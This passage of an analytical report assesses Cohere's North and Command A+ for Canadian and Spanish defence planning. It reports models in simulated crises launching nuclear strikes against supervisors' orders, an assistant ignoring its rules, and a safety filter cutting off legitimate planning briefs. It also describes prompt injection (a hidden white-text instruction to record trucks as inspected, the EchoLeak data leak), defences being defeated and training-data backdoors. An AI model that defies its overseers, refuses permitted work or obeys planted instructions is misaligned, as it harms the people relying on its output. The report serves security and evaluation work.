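Two H100s running the half-byte version of Command A+ would have about 51 GB left after loading the weights. If Command A+ needs about as much working memory as Command A, that is enough for six book-length requests at once, or about 45 requests of 5,000 tokens. The real numbers would be lower because the software around the model also needs memory. Two chips would probably be enough for a 100-person headquarters on a normal day, but staff might have to wait for answers in a crisis, when everyone asked at once.

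Cohere published the weights of Command A+ under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, modify and keep the model without paying. A customer's licence for Command A+ therefore does not expire, although its licence for North still can. Indra could also have used Command A+, Cohere's best model, without signing anything, so the memorandum is mainly useful to Indra if it brings help from Cohere's engineers.

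### How Cohere's models compare

Command A+ is a capable mid-range model, well behind the best. According to The Decoder, it scored just under 37 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had released the previous October, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored about the same. Three months earlier, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 57 and GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, had scored 50. Stronger proprietary and open-weight models have come out since, but Artificial Analysis has revised its index, so their scores cannot be compared with these.

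| Model | Score in 2026 | Could a closed network run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | Only if Google installs it |
| GLM-5 | 50 | Yes, with about 372 GB for its weights at half a byte per parameter |
| Command A+ | Just under 37 | Yes, with about 109 GB at half a byte |
| Gemma 4 31B | About 37 | Yes, with about 62 GB at two bytes |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | About 37 | Only if Anthropic or a cloud partner installs it |

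Google's Gemma has about a seventh as many parameters as Command A+ and fits on a single H100 without rounding its weights. Command A+ may still be better at the work Cohere designed it for, such as searching business documents in many languages, and it uses fewer parameters for each token than Gemma. A buyer should compare the two on its own documents before paying for the larger machine Command A+ needs.

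GLM-5 is much stronger than Command A+ and would fit on a standard server with eight H100s. But few NATO defence ministries would want a Chinese model on a secret network, even if the network had no connection to China.

The Decoder reports that Cohere's Command A+ scored 85 per cent on a test of agents handling telephone-company support, up from 37 per cent for Cohere's previous reasoning model, and 25 per cent on a set of difficult command-line tasks, up from 3 per cent. The support test is closer to what North's users would want, but it is still very different from running a battalion's logistics.

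Cohere's *North 2* says that customers can also use North with their own models, so a ministry could keep North's search, permissions and tools and replace the model with a better open-weight one. This makes North a safer purchase, because the customer does not have to depend on Cohere keeping up with larger rivals, but it also gives the customer less reason to pay Cohere for a model.

### Hidden instructions in documents

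An air gap keeps outsiders from connecting to a network, but it does not stop the network's own users from loading a harmful document. An attacker can hide instructions in a file that an AI agent may later read, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a contractor's maintenance report might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to record every truck as inspected. The logistics officer would not see the instruction, but the agent would read it. Language models receive the user's request and the documents as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish which instructions to follow.

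EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that security researchers disclosed in June 2025, shows how far isolation helps. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. When Copilot later read the email while answering a question, it could send internal data to an outside server without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. On an air-gapped network, the data could not have reached the attacker's server, but similar instructions could still make an agent give a false answer or copy a secret file into a folder that more people can open.

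These attacks usually fail, but an attacker can try many times. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou and colleagues, describes a 2025 competition in which participants tried 1.8 million times to make AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, about 3 per cent. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that, in a demanding test, a single attack on its Claude Opus 4.5 model worked about 5 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten attempts worked about a third of the time. Newer models may resist better, but Cohere does not appear to have published a comparable figure for North.

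An attacker outside a closed network cannot see whether an attempt worked. Open weights reduce this disadvantage, because anyone can download Command A+ and practise on a copy until they find hidden text that reliably fools it.

Kerner reports that North scans prompts for signs of injection. However, a scanner is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

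Limiting what an agent can do is more dependable. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, which fixes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted document. Text in a document can then change the information the agent works with, but cannot add new steps to the plan. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. That loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable on a secret network. But CaMeL would not necessarily catch the false inspection record, because a document can contain false information without containing any instructions.

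Attackers can also tamper with a model before it reaches the customer. Cohere promises "zero hidden backdoors" in Command A+ because its weights are open, but nobody can tell from inspecting 218 billion parameters how the model will behave in every situation. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever the input contained a trigger phrase. That backdoor was harmless, and the models were fairly small. Open weights make it easier for outsiders to look for backdoors, but they do not guarantee that there are none.

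### Secrets, inventions and old information

An agent can also give secrets to a colleague who lacks the clearance to see them. The simplest cause is a mistake in the permissions. For example, a secret deployment plan saved ten years ago in a folder open to the whole base may have stayed private only because nobody looked there, but a good search system will find it in seconds.

Permissions can also change after the search software has copied them. A document-search service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, first filters documents by its stored permissions, then checks the user's current rights before including any in an answer. Cohere does not say in its description of Compass whether the software makes this second check.

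Even with both checks, AWS's *Document-level access controls* warns that its filter is "not a security boundary", because the service accepts whatever identity the customer's application gives it. If the application wrongly identifies a corporal as a colonel, the corporal gets the colonel's documents. AWS also recommends denying access by default, so that a fault in the permissions software withholds documents rather than exposing them.

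If a ministry trains the model on secret files, the model may repeat something from them to anyone who uses it. A document filter can't prevent this because there is no document to block. The ministry can avoid the problem by keeping secrets in the searchable files and out of the training data, or by giving the retrained model only to people cleared for everything it was trained on.

Harmless facts can also become secret in combination. Fuel deliveries, leave cancellations and truck inspections may each be unclassified, but an agent that puts them together could reveal when a unit is leaving. Armed forces already have this problem with human analysts, but an agent can combine records much faster and for many more people. The safest approach is to run a separate system for each classification level and treat every answer as if it were as secret as the most secret material on that system. This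 is expensive and makes the agent less useful to people who work across levels.

Language models also make things up, even when they have real documents to work from. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that search databases of real cases before answering. Between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, the tools gave false statements or cited sources that did not support their answers. The tests were run in 2024, and today's models are probably better. But a citation alone is still not a reason to trust an answer, so the officer has to open the maintenance schedule and check that it supports the agent's answer.

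Old information can be harder to notice because the citation is real and the document, though perhaps last year's version, does say what the agent claims. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found in October 2025 that 20 per cent of AI assistants' answers about the news had major accuracy problems, including outdated information, even though the assistants could search the web. An agent on a closed network cannot search the web, so if a bridge's weight limit changed yesterday and nobody has brought in the new figure, the agent will present the old one as current.

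A ministry can reduce this risk by removing old versions from the search index and showing the date of every source beside the answer. It can also test the agent with questions whose answers are not in its files, and count how often the agent reports that it has no answer.

### Approval for classified data

Neither Canada nor Spain is publicly known to have approved North for classified data. According to Kerner, North holds SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certifications. For these commercial standards, outside auditors check how a company manages security and, in the case of ISO 42001, AI. The certifications are useful evidence that Cohere is careful, but they do not authorise anyone to put classified data into North.

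In Canada, the department responsible for a system assesses its risks, and a senior official decides whether to authorise it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, publishes the guidance and the list of security controls that departments choose from. Each authorisation covers a particular installation, with its own hardware, connections and users, so the Canadian Armed Forces cannot run North on a secret network just because the innovation department uses it. National Defence would have to make its own assessment, and probably a new one after any major change, such as connecting an agent to another database.

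Suppliers that handle classified material under Canadian government contracts must also pass federal security screening, as must their employees who see it. A contractor like Calian could make this easier by having its own cleared staff install and maintain the software.

Spain's National Cryptologic Centre, part of the country's intelligence service, publishes a catalogue of security products it has evaluated. The catalogue lists products approved for classified information separately from those suitable for ordinary government systems. The responsible authority must still accredit each system that uses a product from the classified list. Indra's experience of building military systems should help it obtain accreditation. But the multinational exercises in its memorandum would need further approval, because Spanish accreditation does not entitle Indra to put classified information from NATO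 or Canada on the same system.

Cohere may already have some experience of classified work through its contract with Canada's signals intelligence agency, but the details are secret, so the contract is little help to other buyers trying to judge North. A buyer could first test North on a laboratory network with invented data, which needs much less approval and would still reveal most of the problems with permissions, citations and hidden instructions.

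## What AI support for planning and training means, and how well it works

AI tools can draft military plans far faster than people can. There is much less evidence that the plans are better, and almost none that soldiers learn more from exercises that AI helped to write.

Decision support ranges from short summaries to ranked lists of plans, and the line between helping and deciding is not always clear. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that chooses which sources to search also determines what information the commander has to work with.

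Richard and colleagues divide command and control into command, which sets the aim and the starting conditions, and control, which adjusts things as the situation changes. For example, a brigade commander exercises command by telling a company to be ready to move at 06:00, and an officer exercises control by rerouting a fuel tanker so that the company can do it. They list eight criteria for good command and control, including accurate information, sound decisions and coordinated action. Speed is only one of the eight, but it is the easiest to measure and the most often reported in trials.

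### Four kinds of help

Calian and Indra use broad terms like "mission planning" for several different jobs. One is writing courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff prepares for a commander. Each sets out which units do what, where, when and with what supplies. Another is choosing between these plans, and software could be good at writing them but bad at choosing.

| Function | A correct output | How to check it |
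|---|---|---|
| Summarising information | Includes every fact that matters to the decision, with its source and date, and invents nothing | Compare it with a list of key facts that experts wrote beforehand |
| Proposing courses of action | Plans that obey the orders, that the unit could carry out, and that differ in ways that matter | Check the inputs, redo the sums, and run the plans in a simulation |
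| Comparing courses of action | Judges every plan by the commander's criteria and explains the ranking | Change one input and see whether the ranking changes as it should |
| Preparing or reviewing training | Events that exercise the intended skills, and a review that matches what happened | Have instructors check both, then test the trainees |

Summaries are the easiest to check, although a reader can spot a false statement more easily than a missing fact. Plans are harder to check because several different ones may be good. Simulation can help. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system that drafts plans, runs them in a detailed combat simulation and uses the results as feedback. But a simulation can't show that a road is closed if its map marks the road as open.

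A comparison of plans also depends on how the software measures success. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that scoring plans on enemy casualties or captured ground could favour battles of attrition with heavy losses. A commander who cares more about avoiding losses or staying within the law would need a different ranking.

### An invented resupply

Canada leads a NATO brigade in Latvia that includes Spanish troops, so an exercise there could involve both countries. Suppose a Spanish company with 20 armoured vehicles is almost out of fuel and must start a 150-kilometre move at 06:00. A Canadian logistics officer has two tankers, each carrying 8,000 litres, and asks an AI agent how to get the fuel to the company.

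The agent receives the brigade's order, the company's fuel report, a table of fuel consumption, a road map and the list of tankers. It finds that each vehicle burns 1.6 litres per kilometre and calculates the need:

20 vehicles × 150 km × 1.6 litres = 4,800 litres

One tanker is enough. There are two roads from the depot, a 60-kilometre one with a bridge and a 95-kilometre one without. Assuming that the tankers leave at 03:00 and average 40 kilometres per hour, the agent proposes three courses of action:

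| Option | Fuel | Planned arrival |
|---|---|---|
| A: one tanker by the short road | 8,000 litres | 04:30 |
| B: one tanker by the long road | 8,000 litres | About 05:20 |
| C: one tanker by each road | 16,000 litres | 04:30 and about 05:20 |

It recommends A as the fastest, and ranks C last because it ties up a second tanker for no apparent benefit.

But the figure of 1.6 litres is for driving on roads. The company will be moving across country, where each vehicle burns 3.2 litres per kilometre, so the company needs 9,600 litres. With one tanker's load, the vehicles would run out of fuel after 125 kilometres.

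The map is also out of date, because engineers closed the bridge two days ago. Under option A, the tanker would drive 50 kilometres to the bridge, turn back and take the long road. It would cover 195 kilometres and arrive at about 07:50.

The agent did not propose the best plan, which is to send both tankers by the long road. To catch the agent's two mistakes, the officer had to check which column of the table the fuel figure came from and when somebody last updated the map. Redoing the sums would not have helped, because the arithmetic was right. Asking for more options might not have helped either, because the agent would have based them on the same mistakes. A good system would show the source column and the date of the last map update beside the plan.

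Multinational exercises create more chances for error. An American unit might report its fuel needs in gallons, each about 3.8 litres, and an agent that treated the number as litres would send only about a quarter of what the unit needed.

### The US Air Force's trials

The best-known trials comparing AI-generated options with those of human staffs are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week event, several software teams build tools for one part of managing an air battle, and military personnel try them in a simulation. ExecutiveGov reported that in the first DASH, in 2025, battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. The first scenario provides a baseline, but practice alone could improve results in the second.

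DASH 2, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. But some of the options would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who took part for the Space Force, gave the example of software that picked an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover.

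Overall, the software was about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. About 70 per cent of one supplier's recommendations were valid, and fixing a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. That is impressive for two weeks' work, although that one fault made at least a fifth of the recommendations invalid.

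DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* also reports that two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than a busy crew could read, so the software's ranking would matter more than the number of options. The speed figures are hard to reconcile. Taking eight seconds instead of 16 minutes is 120 times as fast, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, said the machines were 16 times as fast.

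The most striking result came from DASH 3 in September 2025, where American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. They typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

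The test suited the software much better than the people. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately stressed the participants and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, which people partly forgot and the best software did not.

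The company behind the 97 per cent figure had also reworked every spreadsheet and written description so that its tool could use them. An officer in a real headquarters would rarely have data that clean. Such preparation removes problems like the wrong fuel figure and old map in the invented resupply example. The organisers also simulated the weather by hand, although weather had caused the software difficulty in DASH 2.

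Comparing the best of several tools with the typical human result is also a problem. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, so a buyer cannot tell whether 97 per cent was normal or exceptional. It has not said which tools used language models either.

Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her estimate may be a better guide than the 97 per cent figure to what a staff would get.

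In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for three functions: identifying what is out there, matching it with a suitable capability, and generating courses of action. One captain said the crew could finish five or six tasks in the time it had taken to do one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The Air Force was still analysing the data. Errors can also accumulate when tools are linked. If each of three tools were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, the chain would be right only about 73 per cent of the time.

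The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026 and measured crews' performance with and without the new software. Henley describes the comparison in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* but gives no figures for the quality of the plans.

### Language models as planners

Researchers at a US Army laboratory showed early on that a language model could write a course of action. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave a model a mission description and extracts from military doctrine, and it produced plans that a commander could refine. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* reports that the software later went to the army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California. The aim is to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds.

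Others have found the plans less reliable. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, adapted a commercial AI platform from the American company Palantir to plan for a battalion, and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. The platform produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent answers and handled graphics poorly. Its trouble with graphics is a serious weakness because staffs plan largely on maps.

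The most thorough recent test, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), covers mission analysis, the stage before anyone proposes a plan. In mission analysis, a staff reads everything it has and works out its tasks, its limits, what it knows, what it is assuming and what could go wrong. *MA-Bench* gave 20 language models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. Experts had written 1,257 requirements for the resulting briefs, and another language model marked each requirement as a pass or a fail.

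The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. The models as a group did much worse when they had to work something out:

| Where the answer was | Requirements met, all models |
|---|---|
| In one document | 58% |
| Spread across several documents | 49% |
| Nowhere; the model had to infer it | 33% |

Omissions accounted for at least 60 per cent of the failures. In one crisis, the documents named seven partner governments, but a brief by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mentioned only "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate and reads well, but a logistics officer couldn't tell from it whom to ask for fuel. The briefs also contained about four harmful mistakes each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably improve their scores.

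Nobody knows how well people would do on the same test, so a score of 62 per cent for a draft that takes minutes could be excellent or poor. Because a planning team would need a week or more to write one brief, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the experts' time for the requirements instead. The models had to keep to 3,000 words and scored higher without the limit.

In a result that bears directly on sovereignty, the safety filter on Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, cut off nine of its briefs partway through because of their subject. An army would not want to discover such a limit during a crisis, and a supplier that agrees military uses in advance could reasonably advertise that as an advantage.

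### When good advice doesn't help

A staff can receive sound advice and still perform no better. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the simulator company CAE and Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Participants used a drone, a patrol boat, guards and other units to protect a site, responding to intruders, attacks and false alarms. An assistant built on OpenAI models suggested what to do next and answered questions.

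Each person did the task four times, with and without the assistant at both a quiet pace (five threats in ten minutes) and a busy one (14 threats, some at the same time). The order varied so that practice would not favour either condition. An eye tracker recorded where people looked.

The assistant's suggestions were credible, but people did not deal with the threats any better or faster. They did not use it much, and it distracted them, especially when they were busy. It also sometimes invented information or ignored its rules.

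The study had only ten participants, all CAE employees with no military experience. It used older models, and the task may have been simple enough that people didn't need help. It is still more informative than many larger trials because it measured both the quality of the advice and how well people did. The DASH developers had an advantage because they sat beside the battle managers and adjusted their tools to fit the work. Calian and Indra could easily do the same.

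### Simulated wars and nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested what language models do when they make the decisions themselves. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. All five tended to escalate. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed.

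Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have behaved similarly. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, including OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the risk.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and random accidents occasionally made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

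Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less severe choices. No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every game without a deadline but won 75 per cent of those with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

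These games are very different from planning a fuel delivery. The models played heads of state trying to beat a rival, no one could overrule them, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The results are therefore weak evidence that an AI model advising a logistics officer would recommend anything reckless.

They do suggest some useful tests, however. A model that behaves cautiously in a relaxed trial may behave differently when time is short, so a trial should include deadlines. It should also include cases where the right answer is to wait, do less or cancel, because a planner that never suggests these would be dangerous even in an exercise. Testers should also ask each question more than once. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work by Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed what models decided.

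### Training exercises

Calian has already tried using a language model to write exercises. A ten-day exercise can take many months to prepare, and most of the work goes into writing "injects", the messages and incidents that organisers feed to the trainees during it. A large exercise needs hundreds of injects, such as a radio report that a bridge has closed.

Calian's *AI (Artificial Intelligence) Assistant for Military Training* (2023) describes a chatbot for MaestroEDE, the company's software for designing and running exercises. In response to one request, the chatbot drew on Calian's library of past exercises to draft an event with a description, a desired outcome and five injects, which a writer could then review. In another trial, it graded human-written injects red, yellow or green and suggested improvements.

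Calian called the trial a success, and it probably did succeed at producing drafts. But in its account, Calian doesn't say how many drafts the experts accepted, how many hours they saved, or whether trainees benefited from the result. MaestroEDE would be a natural place for Calian to try Cohere's models, because it already has the exercise library and writers who can judge the drafts.

Later research on scenario writing has a similar gap. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) divides the work among several specialised agents and reports that they produced coherent, well-structured scenario elements for large operations. This is useful to people who write exercises, but a coherent scenario can still be too easy or train the wrong skill.

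Language models could also play the enemy. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) lists simulated adversaries and negotiators among the possible uses. An opponent that writes its own messages and reacts to what trainees do would be more flexible than a script. But Payne's games suggest a risk that trainees who practise against an opponent that never makes a concession might learn that offering a compromise is pointless, and act on that in a real crisis.

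Reviewing an exercise is closer to what language models do well, since it starts with summarising many records. Dstl's *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge* describes research with the engineering company Frazer-Nash on using the models to make sense of the output of war games. In the invented resupply, a good review would trace the late tanker to the old map. If the review wrongly blamed the driver, the staff would make the same mistake next time.

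None of this work measured whether trainees learned more. Doing better with an AI assistant is not evidence of learning, because the assistant may be doing the part the trainee needed to practise. An officer who always gets a finished fuel calculation may never learn to notice a wrong one. The only convincing evidence would be that trainees later did better on a new problem without the assistant.

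### What this means for Calian and Indra

As far as outsiders can tell, none of these experiments used North or IndraMind. Indra promised "cognitive superiority" when it launched IndraMind, according to ASDNews, but the launch announcement contains no test results. Calian hopes for "faster, higher quality operational and training insights" from Cohere's software. The experiments make the gain in speed quite believable, but it is still unclear whether quality would improve.

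Cohere could start filling the gap cheaply by running Command A+ on MA-Bench. Its models were not among the 20 tested, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have published the documents, the requirements and the scoring software. A bad score would be a useful warning, though a good one would not prove that the model can help a Canadian or Spanish headquarters, because the test follows American planning doctrine.

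Indra's plans for multinational exercises are the harder case. Richard and colleagues describe a coalition in which each country's AI system has its own rules and secrets, and the systems exchange summaries in ordinary language. If a Spanish summary left out the words "across country", a Canadian system could get the wrong fuel figure even if it was working perfectly. Testing each country's system separately would not reveal this problem.

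Agents with memory, like those in North 2, are also difficult to test because they change as people use them. Richard and colleagues argue that such an agent is no longer quite the system that was tested. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the practices cannot support broad claims about how these agents will behave. Narrower claims are more realistic. For example, Calian might be able to show that North helps logistics staff plan resupply in exercises, but not that it "improves military decision-making".

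### A test that Calian or Indra could run

Calian could test that narrow claim with 20 small teams of experienced logistics staff. Each team would write 12 resupply plans, six with North and six with the software it normally uses, in random order and under realistic deadlines. The teams would first need time to learn North. Everyone would work from the same untidy documents, without the help that the best DASH tool had.

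Some of the scenarios would contain planted errors, such as an old map or a fuel figure for the wrong terrain. In a few, the right decision would be to postpone the move. Calian would keep the same version of North throughout and clear its memory between scenarios. It would also run North on each problem ten times without a team to see how much the answers varied.

At least three experienced planners from outside both companies would grade the plans without knowing which ones North had helped with. One grader is not enough, because even qualified planners disagree. When four of them graded the same 190 items for MA-Bench, they split two against two on 26. A simulation with correct maps and fuel figures could check whether each plan would have worked.

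Calian should publish its targets before the trial starts, so it cannot choose a flattering measure afterwards. The table gives an example, with invented figures for the teams' normal performance.

| Measure | Normal software | Success with North |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that would work | 70% | At least 85% |
| Plans with a dangerous error | 10% | No more than 10% |
| Planted errors that the team caught | 60% | At least 60% |
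| Average time, including checking | 60 minutes | 45 minutes or less |

The trial would produce 120 plans of each kind. If North really raised the share of workable plans from 70 to 85 per cent, the trial would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase at the usual statistical standard. That chance could be somewhat lower if some teams were much better than others. The trial could also miss a small rise in dangerous errors, so the graders should examine each dangerous error individually.

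North could still be worth buying, at least for routine work, if the plans were no better but took half the time. If it saved time but teams caught fewer of the planted errors, Calian should not use it for planning until it had fixed the problem, even if the average plan looked good.

Indra could run the same trial with Spanish and Canadian teams working together, giving them matching documents in Spanish and English. It would then check that the quantities, times and restrictions in the Spanish and English plans matched. Any difference in a fuel total or a restricted area would count as a failure, even if both plans read well.

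Training needs a separate trial. Calian could write two sets of exercises with the same objectives, one by hand and one with North's help, and randomly assign trainees to them. A month later, all the trainees would plan a new operation without AI, and instructors who didn't know which exercises they had done would grade them. If the two groups did equally well and North had cut the writing time by a third, Calian could fairly say that North helps it prepare equally effective exercises faster. It could say that North improves training only if the trainees given the AI-assisted exercises did better.

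## Who decides when an AI system recommends

Calian, Indra and Cohere have not explained who would make the final decision when their software recommends a military plan. Suppliers often promise a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before the system's output takes effect. Someone who clicks "approve" every few seconds would meet that definition, so a useful definition of human control has to cover what the person is able to do.

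### What human control requires

A person controls a decision that an AI system has recommended if they:

- can see the grounds for the recommendation, such as the documents and figures behind it;
- have enough time to check them;
- can reject the recommendation and do something else;
- answer for the result.

Governments use vaguer terms. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in talks on autonomous weapons. None of these phrases commits a government to giving an officer five minutes, rather than five seconds, to check a recommendation.

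The table applies the four conditions to three kinds of recommendation.

| Condition | Ship maintenance schedule | Ranked list of plans | Target approved in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the grounds | Yes | Partly | Barely |
| Has time to check | Yes | Depends on the deadline | No |
| Can reject it | Yes | Yes, if staff can write another plan | Only formally |
| Answers for the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

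Suppose an agent proposes replacing a patrol ship's cooling pump before servicing its generator. The agent may be wrong, but the engineer makes the decision and can check the inspection records, think about it for a day and swap the two jobs.

A commander who receives three ranked plans has less control, because they cannot see the options the software left out. In the hypothetical resupply example, the best plan was not on the agent's list. The commander can reject all three, but that helps only if the staff still have the time and skill to write a fourth.

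The third case is a target nomination, a proposal to attack a particular person, vehicle or building. An officer might see a photograph, a location and a confidence score of 92 per cent, and have 20 seconds to respond. The officer cannot examine the intelligence behind the score or find out whether families have moved into the building since the photograph. They can press "reject", but they have no more reason to reject this target than any other.

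That officer would still be responsible for the attack. In *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* (Reevely, 2026), Leah West, a Carleton University professor and former Canadian Forces officer, argues that people who approve a strike, or let an AI system direct one, answer for it even if they do not understand how the system works. That gives officers a good reason to demand time and information, but does not ensure they get either.

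Quick approval is sometimes acceptable. West points out that automated systems already defend ships from incoming fire, which is not very controversial because few civilians are at risk. The time a person needs depends on who could be hurt and how hard it is to tell them from legitimate targets.

### What the companies promise

Indra Group makes its clearest promise about human control in the civilian part of its announcement, where it says "the final decision" on the planned platform for small exporters will continue to depend on people. For defence, Indra writes only that the software would support teams "in planning and executing scenarios" and offer them recommendations. "Support" implies that people would decide, but Indra does not repeat its promise about the final decision. "Executing" also suggests that the software could advise teams during an operation, when there is less time to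 check its recommendations.

In its announcement, Calian lists faster decision-making first among its aims and does not mention human oversight. Thales and Cohere do promise human oversight of the maintenance agents in their October announcement about their work for the Canadian navy, carried by WebWire. In it, Ivan Zhang of Cohere says navy personnel will stay "firmly in control".

The strongest assurances therefore cover export deals and ship maintenance, where mistakes are easiest to correct. This may only reflect who wrote each press release. Calian and Cohere may have agreed on strict approval rules that they left out of theirs. "Firmly in control" could also mean anything from fully reviewing the agent's work to pressing a single button.

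In March 2026, Reevely asked Cohere whether it would insist on contract terms to keep its tools out of autonomous weapons. Its spokesperson, Kyle Lastovica, did not answer directly, but wrote that Cohere works with allied governments that have "established legal, regulatory, and oversight systems". Cohere seems to be letting its customers set the limits on how its tools are used.

It has a commercial reason to do so. Anthropic barred the US military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire with no human involvement, according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). Reevely reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then declared the company a supply-chain risk and announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Any smaller company hoping to sell to allied armed forces would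 have seen the commercial risk of setting such limits.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good.

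There is little research on automation bias in soldiers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report what they call the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds, and the tail or wings were sometimes hidden. After each answer, most received a second opinion, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers.

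Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. They compared results on the easier pictures, where a careful person could work out the right answer without help.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all AI trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same error when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
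| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all AI trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the most useful because it covers only the cases in which the advice was wrong. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but they still did so about one time in 12, which would be a worrying rate for target nominations.

Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion, but the figures are probably far too high. If the AI was right in about half the trials, the cadets failed to switch in nearly nine out of ten of those. The count probably includes cadets who already had the right answer, so had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

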